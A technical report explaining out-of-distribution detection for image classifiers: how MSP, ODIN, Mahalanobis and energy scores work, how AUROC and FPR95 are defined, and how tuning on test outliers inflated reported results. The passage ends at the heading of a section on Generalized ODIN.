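# Out-of-distribution detectors tuned to particular pairs of datasets

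## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model in use is unlike the data the model learned from. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Researchers call data from the training distribution in-distribution (ID) data, and data from any other distribution out-of-distribution (OOD) data, or outliers. In image benchmarks, the outliers are mostly pictures of classes absent from training. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the field's name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which also set the pattern that most later work follows for testing detectors.

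An ordinary classifier has no way to decline an input. Its last layer produces one raw number per known class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so a network trained only on cats and dogs has to split all the probability between "cat" and "dog", whatever the picture shows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a classifier may label an airplane with high confidence if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs. The exponential in the formula adds to this overconfidence, because a small increase in one logit can shift most of the probability to that class. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten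 digits, and the probability of its top digit averaged 91%.

### Why a warning matters

The safety motive for out-of-distribution detection is older than most of the detectors. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed changes in the input distribution among five practical research problems behind machine learning accidents. They worried most about silent failure. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, yet often reports high confidence in its mistakes. A medical classifier may give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody sends the case to a doctor. They wanted models to often perform well on new data, and they wanted some signal when a model performs badly, so that the system can act cautiously or ask a person.

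OOD detection attempts the second, but only approximately. A classifier can mislabel an ordinary picture and correctly label an unusual one. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore treated predicting errors and detecting outliers as separate problems, although they tried the same score on both.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) compares the care that powerful AI systems will need with the care taken at nuclear power plants and on aircraft carriers, where anomaly detectors warn operators of possible hazards. A detector has to catch nearly all hazards and raise few false alarms, because operators who hear too many alarms start to ignore them. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted detectors for deliberate misuse, since people with bad intentions have every reason to try something new. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021)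 gives the more everyday example of a self-driving system that meets an object it never saw in training, issues a warning and hands control to the driver. Researchers still study the link between distribution shift and safety, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of shift with particular safety problems.

In all these cases, nobody listed the important outlier beforehand. If engineers could list it, they could usually collect examples and train on them.

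### A score, a threshold and a decision

A detector computes one number for each input, the detector score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. If a high score means the input looks familiar, the detector accepts the input as ID when $S(x)\ge\lambda$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Some papers reverse the sign so that a high score means the input looks unfamiliar, but the method is the same.

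The simplest score is the one Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k\, p(y=k\mid x)$$

Suppose a three-class network assigns probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 to one picture and 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to another. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the highest probability as the score, so the pictures score 0.97 and 0.40, and a threshold of 0.6 accepts the first and flags the second as out-of-distribution. MSP became the baseline in large part because it needs no retraining and no examples of outliers.

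*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found no formal definition of an outlier even in the field's founding papers, and supplied one. Roughly, a distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to the training distribution if almost all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. For example, pictures of cars labelled "car" are OOD for a dataset of labelled animals. Benchmarks mostly use a simpler rule, that the outliers' classes must not overlap with the training classes. Both definitions specify only what an outlier is not, so a vast range of things could count as one.

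### Testing on pairs of datasets

Testing a detector requires outliers, which Hendrycks and Gimpel took from existing datasets. In their protocol, the experimenter trains a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles. The experimenter then mixes CIFAR-10 test images, which were not used in training, with images from another dataset, resized if necessary. The detector scores every image without access to its origin, and the experimenter measures how well the scores separate the two groups. One ID dataset and one outlier dataset used this way form a dataset pair.

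The usual measure of separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random outlier, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, if three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three outliers score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, there are nine ways to pair an ID image with an outlier. The ID image scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%.

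By this measure the baseline did well. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 95% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of scenes as outliers. With handwritten digits as ID data and letters in printed typefaces as outliers, the AUROC was 85%, even though the network's top probability on the letters averaged 92%. This was possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and the digits tended to score even higher. The results for text showed an early sign of trouble. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles, the baseline separated those articles from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but from weblogs with only 61%. Hendrycks and Gimpel described the weblogs as unusually close to the training data.

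### One threshold, and two meanings of FPR95

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system has to use one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is therefore commonly reported alongside it. In its most intuitive form, FPR95 is the share of outliers the detector accepts when the threshold is set so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With only three ID images, the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.6. It then also accepts the outlier at 0.7, which makes FPR95 one in three.

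Even a detector with a good FPR95 can raise many false alarms. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs flags the other 5%. If one input in a thousand is an outlier and FPR95 is 10%, the detector raises roughly 55 false alarms for every outlier it catches. Neither FPR95 nor AUROC reflects how rare outliers are, which heavily affects alarm fatigue.

Papers also differ on which group they count as "positive", which makes their false positive rates hard to compare. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, counts ID images as positive, so its false positive rate is the share of outliers accepted. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts outliers as positive. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers, and its FPR95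 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged.

The two figures can differ widely. Suppose there are 100 ID images and 100 outliers, and ten of the outliers score above every ID image while the other ninety score below them all. A threshold that accepts 95 of the ID images also accepts ten outliers, so the first version of FPR95 is 10%. To catch 95 outliers, the threshold has to be above some of the ten high scorers, and therefore above every ID image, so the second version is 100%. The AUROC is 90% either way, because swapping the labels and reversing the sign of the score doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly.

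*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers cite one another's results but switch between the two versions without explanation. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses a third label, FNR@95, for what Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich call a false positive rate. Definitions still differ. Zhang and colleagues count outliers as positive, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID images as positive. An FPR95 is therefore hard to interpret without its definition. In this report, FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted.

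### Kinds of shift

Test data can differ from training data through semantic shift or covariate shift. Semantic shift introduces new classes. Covariate shift changes how the known classes look, through blur, style or image source, but not their labels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two independent axes. It illustrates semantic shift with a vision system that encounters a bicycle for the first time, and covariate shift with one that has to work at night among familiar objects. Pairing ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes with SSB-hard, a set of 980 other categories from the larger ImageNet collection, gives mainly semantic shift. Pairing ImageNet with ImageNet-C, which shows the same classes with noise, blur and other corruptions, gives covariate shift.

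Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues argue that a blurry image of a dog still shows a dog, that a human annotator would not mark it as unknown, and that rejecting it discards a prediction the classifier might have got right. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* argues for a warning at night, when the classifier's accuracy is likely to fall. The two positions suit different purposes, and a single AUROC cannot measure how well a detector serves both.

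Researchers also sort outliers by how far they are from the training data. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is a near shift because, although the classes differ, both datasets consist of small colour pictures of objects taken from the same parent collection. CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, is a far shift because both the content and the low-level statistics of the images change. A high AUROC on the second pair is therefore hard to interpret, since the detector may be responding to the absence of any known class or only to the smooth colours and simple edges of the house numbers.

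Whether an outlier dataset counts as near or far depends on the in-distribution dataset it is paired with. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) count FashionMNIST as near for MNIST and far for CIFAR-10. The sorting rule also varies, and for the CIFAR datasets it is based on image content. ImageNet's classes are so diverse that Zhang and colleagues instead grouped its outlier sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps that grouping. The finding that near outliers are harder to detect on ImageNet therefore follows partly from how the groups were defined.

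### The datasets that recur

- **CIFAR-10:** 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck.
- **CIFAR-100:** the same size and number of pictures in 100 classes, none shared with CIFAR-10, though some come close ("pickup truck" beside "truck").
- **SVHN:** colour photographs of house numbers, 32 by 32 pixels, labelled with the digits 0 to 9.
- **MNIST:** 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits.
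- **FashionMNIST:** greyscale images of clothing and shoes in the same format as MNIST.
- **TinyImageNet:** 200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, which experimenters crop or shrink further to match CIFAR.
- **LSUN:** photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and towers, also cropped or shrunk for use with CIFAR.
- **CelebA:** about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, common in work on generative models.
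- **ImageNet:** about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual large-scale test.

### From a few pairs to outliers nobody chose

Designers want to infer from a detector's success on a few dataset pairs, such as those that include SVHN, that it will also work on outliers nobody chose in advance. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich note that the distribution of outliers may be hard to know beforehand in real applications.

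A score on a dataset pair is much better evidence about future ID images than about outliers in general. If deployment resembles the benchmark, the ID test images come from the same distribution as the ID images the system will meet later, so ordinary statistics apply to them. The outliers, however, all come from one dataset. The 26,032 test images in SVHN give a very precise AUROC for house numbers but almost no information about medical scans or unfamiliar road vehicles. For a claim about outliers in general, the sample size is closer to the number of outlier datasets, which researchers picked because they were free, labelled and easy to resize.

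That number is small, and effectively smaller because some of the datasets are similar. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes the typical evaluation as one ID dataset with several outlier datasets whose classes do not overlap with it. For CIFAR, *DAVIS* (2026) uses six standard far-shift sets: Textures, SVHN, Places, iSUN, and LSUN in a cropped and a resized version. Four of the six are scene photographs. *DAVIS* also adds two near-shift sets, which many earlier papers did not. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) objects that the usual CIFAR tests compare cats, cars and birds with bedrooms and towers, and that practical cases seldom look like that.

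Hendrycks and Gimpel saw no need for later work to use their datasets, and encouraged researchers to choose a variety of tasks for themselves. This freedom made selective reporting easier, and by 2022 Yang, Wang and colleagues were complaining that some papers reported results only on the datasets where their methods did well.

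## How ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector raised scores on far-shift pairs

On the standard dataset pairs, the MSP baseline's FPR95 was often above 33% with CIFAR-10 classifiers. In 2017 Liang and colleagues posted ODIN, which cut it to under 10% on one kind of network. ODIN is a post-hoc detector, meaning it works with an already trained classifier without retraining it.

ODIN starts by running the image through the classifier and dividing every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The top probability becomes

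$$S(x;T)=\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

Next it calculates, for every colour value of every pixel, whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise this top probability. It moves each value by a small step $\varepsilon$ in the helpful direction:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

ODIN then runs the altered image through the classifier, computes $S(\tilde{x};T)$ and accepts the image as ID if that score exceeds the threshold. With $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the procedure reduces to MSP. The classifier still labels the original image, so ODIN does not change its predictions. ODIN adds a gradient calculation and a second pass through the network for every input.

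### Why a large temperature changes the ranking

A three-class network might give two images the logits (6, 0, 0) and (10, 5, 0). At $T=1$ their top probabilities are about 0.995 and 0.993, so MSP ranks the first image as slightly more familiar. At $T=1000$ all the probabilities are close to one third, but the top ones are about 0.3347 and 0.3350, so the second image now ranks as slightly more familiar.

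To see why, write $f_{\max}$ for the top logit, $\bar f$ for the mean of all $N$ logits, and divide the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_{\max}/T}$:

$$S(x;T)=\frac{1}{\sum_k e^{-(f_{\max}-f_k)/T}}$$

When $T$ is large every exponent is tiny, and $e^{-u}$ is nearly $1-u$. The sum is then roughly $N-N(f_{\max}-\bar f)/T$, which gives

$$S(x;T)\approx\frac{1}{N}\left(1+\frac{f_{\max}-\bar f}{T}\right)$$

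$N$ and $T$ are the same for every image, so the ranking depends only on the gap between the top logit and the mean logit. In the example, the mean logits are 2 and 5 and the gaps are 4 and 5, which reproduces 0.3347 and 0.3350.

At $T=1$ the exponentials give most of the weight to the runner-up, so the first image scores higher because its top logit leads by 6 rather than 5. This weighting can lower the scores of in-distribution images. Liang and colleagues show the outputs for a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog, where the logit for "cat" is close behind "dog" and the logits for vehicles are far lower. For a cropped TinyImageNet picture, one logit is high and the others are close together. MSP gives the dog a lower score because its "cat" logit is high, whereas a high temperature gives the gap between "dog" and "truck" as much weight as the gap between "dog" and "cat".

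Raising $T$ above about 100 made little difference. Liang and colleagues also proved that, without the input step, the detection error approaches a constant as $T$ grows, as expected once the ranking has settled. The LogitGap score in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) directly uses the raw margins between the top logit and the rest.

### Why nudging the input helps

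The input step adapts the method used to make adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters slightly to cause a wrong prediction. ODIN raises the score of the class that already scores highest, instead of lowering the correct class's score as the attacker does, so it needs no label.

For a small step, the change in the log score is approximately $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients:

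$$\log S(\tilde{x};T)\approx\log S(x;T)+\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial \log S(x;T)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Suppose two images have the same score and only two input values each. If the gradients are (3, −2) for one and (1, −0.5) for the other, a step of 0.01 raises the first log score by 0.05 and the second by 0.015, so the scores now differ. The step therefore helps if ID images tend to have larger gradients than outliers with similar scores. Liang and colleagues measured this for CIFAR-10 and found that it held for most of their outlier datasets, but nothing in the method guarantees it for other networks or datasets. Too large a step made detection worse, probably because the linear approximation breaks down.

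A common step size is 0.0014, which is less than one level on the usual 256-level colour scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) still runs ODIN with that value and $T=1000$ as fixed defaults.

Either part of ODIN, temperature scaling or input perturbation, can greatly lower FPR95 on its own. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped LSUN scenes as outliers, Liang and colleagues chose $\varepsilon=0$, so temperature scaling alone lowered FPR95 from 39.3% to 8.7%. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with Gaussian noise as outliers, they chose $T=1$, so input perturbation alone lowered it from 95.4% to 0.2%.

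### ODIN's results

Liang and colleagues trained two image classifiers on each CIFAR dataset, a 100-layer DenseNet and a Wide ResNet. A DenseNet passes each layer's output to the later layers in its block, while a Wide ResNet has fewer but much wider layers. The outliers came mainly from TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN. They made two versions each of TinyImageNet and LSUN, one by cropping a random 32 by 32 patch from each picture and the other by shrinking the whole picture to that size. For each pair, they chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 held-out images from the outlier dataset, then tested on the remaining images. The table gives FPR95 for MSP and then ODIN.

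| ID data | Outliers | DenseNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% → 4.3% | 38.9% → 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 40.8% → 7.5% | 45.6% → 25.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | 39.3% → 8.7% | 35.0% → 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 33.6% → 3.8% | 35.0% → 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% → 17.3% | 66.6% → 43.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 82.2% → 44.3% | 79.2% → 55.9% |
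| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, cropped | 69.4% → 17.6% | 74.0% → 39.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 83.3% → 44.0% | 82.2% → 56.5% |

ODIN improved every row, but the abstract quotes only the top left cell, where the DenseNet's FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. That result depends heavily on the choice of network. On the same pair, the Wide ResNet still accepted 23.4% of the outliers, although its error rate on CIFAR-10 was lower than the DenseNet's (3.7% against 4.8%). With a narrower Wide ResNet, the design Hendrycks and Gimpel had used for the baseline, FPR95 on this pair fell only from 49.8% to 36.7%.

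AUROC changed less than FPR95. On cropped TinyImageNet, it rose from 95.3% to 99.1% for the DenseNet and from 92.9% to 94.2% for the Wide ResNet.

The CIFAR-100 rows show large gains but also large remaining errors. Cropped outliers were much easier to detect than resized ones. Liang and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a random crop often contains only local detail, while a resized image keeps its overall layout and so looks more like a CIFAR image. They measured how far each set was from CIFAR-100 using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two sets of images, and got 0.41 for cropped TinyImageNet but only 0.088 for resized TinyImageNet. Both sets came from the same source, so the difference in preparation alone changed the DenseNet's FPR95 from 17.3% on cropped images to 44.3% on resized ones.

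### The Mahalanobis detector

ODIN uses only the classifier's outputs and their gradients. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) instead measured how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. The features are the vector $\phi(x)$ that the network computes before the logits.

Their detector first averages the features of the training images in each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$. It then computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all the classes together, which records how features spread around their own class means. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

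$$M(x)=\max_c\,-\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by how much the training data normally vary along it. Suppose there are two features and two classes, with means $A=(0,0)$ and $B=(10,0)$. The features have variance 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, and no correlation. Consider the points $P=(3,0)$ and $Q=(0,2)$. In ordinary distance $Q$ is closer to $A$, at 2 against 3. But the squared Mahalanobis distances to $A$ are

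$$\frac{3^2}{4}=2.25\quad\text{for }P,\qquad \frac{2^2}{0.25}=16\quad\text{for }Q$$

Both points are farther from $B$, at 12.25 and 41, so their scores are −2.25 and −16. A threshold of −9 accepts $P$, which is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, and flags $Q$, which is 4 standard deviations away.

MSP wrongly gives the outlier $Q$ higher confidence than $P$. If the two classes are equally common Gaussians with these means and variances, the probability of class $A$ depends only on the horizontal position, and is about 0.993 at $P$ and above 0.99999 at $Q$. *CORE* (2026) describes this as a blind spot shared by all scores computed from logits alone, because any part of the features that the final layer's weights map to zero has no effect on the logits.

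Lee and colleagues justified the formula with a known result. If the features in each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share a covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities in exactly the softmax form. They inferred that a trained softmax classifier might have Gaussian features. The converse does not hold, however, because many other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. An experiment gave better support. They assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean and roughly matched the softmax classifier's accuracy.

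### Two additions that produced most of the lead

Lee and colleagues added an input step like ODIN's, except that it changes the image to raise $M(x)$ instead of the top probability. They also computed a score $M_\ell$ at the end of each block of layers $\ell$ and combined the scores as $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. They fitted the weights $\alpha_\ell$ by logistic regression on a small validation set that included outliers from the test pair.

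Their breakdown shows the effect of each part for a 34-layer ResNet, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as outliers. They report the share of outliers caught, which the table converts to FPR95.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| With the input step | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| With several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
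| With both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

The Mahalanobis distance alone beat MSP but scored far below ODIN. With either addition the detector overtook ODIN, and with both it missed fewer than 4% of the house-number images.

Lee and colleagues ran their other tests on resized TinyImageNet and LSUN images from ODIN's test set, which Liang had released with the detector. The full Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on every pair they tried. When a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 was tested with LSUN as the outliers, FPR95 was 83.3% for MSP, 58.8% for ODIN and 8.6% for Mahalanobis.

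On TinyImageNet and LSUN, scores from early layers often separated in-distribution from out-of-distribution images better than scores from the final features did. Early layers mostly respond to edges, colours and textures, which suggests that some of the improvement came from differences in low-level image statistics, such as the traces that resizing leaves. The detector could have picked up these differences without detecting that the classes were new.

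### Where the distance gets its signal

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) studied the same ResNet and the same pair of datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They doubted the explanation based on Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, because softmax classifiers tend to stretch each class's features outwards from the origin in a different direction, which gives the classes different covariances.

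They split the 512 final features into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered from the most variation to the least. In these terms the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum

$$\sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the image's offset from the mean along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the training data's variance along it. Directions with little variance get a large weight, like the vertical direction in the example above.

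Classifying CIFAR-10 with only the first nine components gave 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But the 503 minor components worked better for detection. A distance using only those had an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 88.1% for the nine major components and 93.9% for the full distance. When Kamoi and Kobayashi ignored the classes and measured distance from a single mean, with one covariance for all the data, AUROC was still 93.9%.

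On this pair, the detector worked mainly because house numbers produced unusual values in directions that the classifier barely used. This signal is useful but different from low confidence about the class, which explains why the two detectors complement each other. With a DenseNet on the same pair, ODIN had an AUROC of 95.5%, the class-free distance had 97.7%, and a combination of the two reached 99.4%.

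The Gaussian assumption also fits many ImageNet classifiers poorly. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the lengths of these classifiers' feature vectors vary far more than they would under Gaussians with a shared covariance. As a result, the detector wrongly classifies images with short feature vectors, including some plain single-colour ones, as in-distribution. Rescaling every vector to length one before fitting the means and covariance reduces the problem. They also describe an earlier modification, the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all classes and is meant to detect outliers that resemble the training data.

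### The energy score

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, returns to the logits and is much simpler to run:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Familiar images should have low energy, so the detector uses $-E(x)$ as its score. At $T=1$, the link to MSP is

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=f_{\max}(x)+E(x)$$

MSP therefore depends only on the difference between the top logit and $-E(x)$, so it doesn't reflect the logits' overall level. Logits of (6, 0, 0) and (10, 4, 4) both give an MSP of about 0.995, but their negative energies are 6.005 and 10.005. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

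With the energy score, Liu and colleagues found that raising the temperature $T$ from 1 towards 1,000 made detection worse, the opposite of its effect in ODIN. By the same approximation as before, $-E(x)$ is close to $T\log N+\bar f$ for large $T$, so the score ranks images by their mean logit and gives the largest logit no special weight. They fixed $T=1$, which leaves only the threshold to choose.

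"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" also argues that energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs. That claim is stronger than the training objective supports. Adding the same amount to all of an image's logits shifts its energy by that amount but doesn't change its softmax probabilities or classification loss. Standard training therefore doesn't determine an image's energy, so the score has to be justified by how well it works.

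The tests again used the six standard far-shift sets for CIFAR. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 51.0% for MSP, 35.7% for ODIN, 37.1% for a Mahalanobis detector using only the final features, and 33.0% for energy. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% with MSP to 91.9% with energy, while Mahalanobis reached 93.3%. On SVHN, energy improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%, so energy did better near the chosen threshold and worse elsewhere. Energy was still a poor detector with CIFAR-100 as ID data, where the average FPR95 fell from 80.4% with MSP to 73.6% with energy.

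The averages also combine very different results. On the CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis accepted 12.9% of SVHN images but 68.6% of Places images. MSP accepted 59.5% of the Places images. Newer detectors still use energy as a component. *TriScore* (2026) uses it after subtracting each class's average logit, because some classes have high logits for reasons unrelated to the image.

### How solid the separation was

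The improvements on these pairs were real. With about 9,000 test outliers, sampling error on an FPR95 of 4.3% is roughly 0.2 percentage points, far smaller than the fall of 30 points. Lee and colleagues also reran ODIN on a DenseNet of the same design trained on CIFAR-10. They got FPR95 values of 7.6% on resized TinyImageNet and 3.8% on resized LSUN, where Liang and colleagues had reported 7.5% and 3.8%. The results matched less closely for CIFAR-100, where the rerun gave 58.8% on resized LSUN, compared with 44.0% originally.

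The Mahalanobis result on SVHN also held up when another group tuned the detector without outliers. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) gave all layers equal weight and chose the input step from ID images alone. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector accepted 9.4% of SVHN images, compared with 59.5% for MSP. ODIN lost much more of its lead over MSP under similar restrictions.

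These figures measure how well the detectors separate in-distribution images from scenes, house numbers, shrunken photographs and noise. When Liang and colleagues instead trained on 80 CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers, ODIN barely improved on MSP.

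## Settings chosen with the outliers used for testing

On those 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes, the DenseNet version of ODIN used a temperature of 1 and a step of 0.0002, which makes it almost identical to MSP. With resized TinyImageNet images as outliers, it used a temperature of 1,000 and a step of 0.0022. The settings differ because Liang and colleagues chose them separately for each outlier dataset, using images from that dataset.

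Each search tested 210 combinations of 10 temperatures between 1 and 1,000 and 21 step sizes evenly spaced from 0 to 0.004. It selected the combination with the lowest FPR95 on the 1,000 held-out outliers.

No outlier image was used for both tuning and testing, so the search could not fit the settings to the test images themselves, but it did fit them to the same kind of outlier. The resulting FPR95 values estimate how well ODIN works for someone who already has 1,000 examples of the outliers that will turn up later. Someone with that many examples could train an ordinary classifier to recognise them. Liang and colleagues found that FPR95 became stable only with more than about 1,000 tuning images.

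Settings like temperature and step size are hyperparameters, and choosing them using the test outliers is a form of hyperparameter leakage. Information about the test data gets into the detector through these settings, even though the network never trains on an outlier.

### How far ODIN's settings carried over

Liang and colleagues wrote that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant", and supported this with an experiment in an appendix. They tuned ODIN on one outlier dataset and tested it on the others, using seven outlier datasets and two networks trained on CIFAR-10.

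On the DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets gave exactly the same results because tuning on each of them led to the same settings, a temperature of 1,000 and a step of 0.0014. Only cropped LSUN led to a different choice, a step of zero, so the experiment compared only two settings rather than seven. With the settings from cropped LSUN, FPR95 rose from 7.5% to 14.9% on resized TinyImageNet and from 6.3% to 12.6% on iSUN. With the settings from the other six sets, FPR95 on cropped LSUN rose from 8.1% to 13.8%. MSP's FPR95 was between 37% and 41% on these three datasets, so ODIN kept most of its lead.

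With the Wide ResNet, however, most of ODIN's improvement over MSP on cropped LSUN depended on tuning with the same outliers used for testing. ODIN's FPR95 was 21.8% with settings tuned on cropped LSUN and 31.3% with settings tuned on resized TinyImageNet, against 35.0% for MSP.

All seven datasets were also far shifts, made up of cropped or shrunken photographs and two kinds of noise. The experiment supports only the claim that settings tuned on one far shift usually still beat MSP on another when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues did not repeat it for CIFAR-100, where the steps chosen for the DenseNet ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038 and the temperature chosen for the noise datasets was 1. They also did not report how the far-shift settings would have performed on the 20 held-out classes, where the best temperature was a thousand times lower.

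### Fitting the Mahalanobis weights

The Mahalanobis detector took more information from the outliers. For each dataset pair, Lee and colleagues fitted the layer weights on a validation set of 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers. Their logistic regression predicted from the layer scores which dataset an image came from:

$$P(\text{ID}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x))}}$$

The detector score was the output of this regression, a small supervised classifier trained on labelled examples of the two datasets it later has to separate. If shrunken photographs look unusual in an early layer, the regression gives that layer a large weight, and it gives almost no weight to layers that don't help separate that pair. Lee and colleagues also used the validation set to choose the size of the input step.

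A later experiment by Li and colleagues indicates how much a detector can gain from settings chosen with the test outliers. They took features from four ImageNet classifiers and kept only the principal components that worked best for a given outlier dataset. They could identify these components only by using the outliers. Keeping only those components raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. With one of the classifiers, the components chosen for ImageNet-OOD, which contains pictures of classes outside the standard 1,000, worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist.

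Lee and colleagues acknowledged that examples of the outliers are often unavailable. Instead of using an outlier dataset, they made adversarial examples from ID images and tuned the detectors to separate these from the originals. They used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The table shows FPR95 with SVHN as outliers, first for detectors tuned on SVHN and then for those tuned on adversarial examples; MSP needs no tuning.

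| Network and ID data | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 59.8% | 13.8% → 29.5% | 9.2% → 10.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 29.4% → 60.2% | 17.5% → 37.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 67.5% | 13.5% → 59.7% | 3.6% → 24.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.7% | 37.3% → 87.8% | 8.1% → 58.1% |

Lee and colleagues' conclusion that their detector could be tuned this way "while maintaining its performance" holds in the top row but not in the bottom one, where the share of house numbers it accepted rose sevenfold. Results on LSUN were also uneven. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the DenseNet's FPR95 stayed at 8.6%, while the ResNet's rose from 9.1% to 43.4%.

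They also wrote that their detector, tuned on adversarial examples, outperformed even ODIN tuned on real outliers, but the last three rows of the table contradict this. The Mahalanobis detector did beat both MSP and ODIN on every pair when none of them used outliers. The size of its advantage depended heavily on whether it had been tuned on images of house numbers.

### Generalized ODIN

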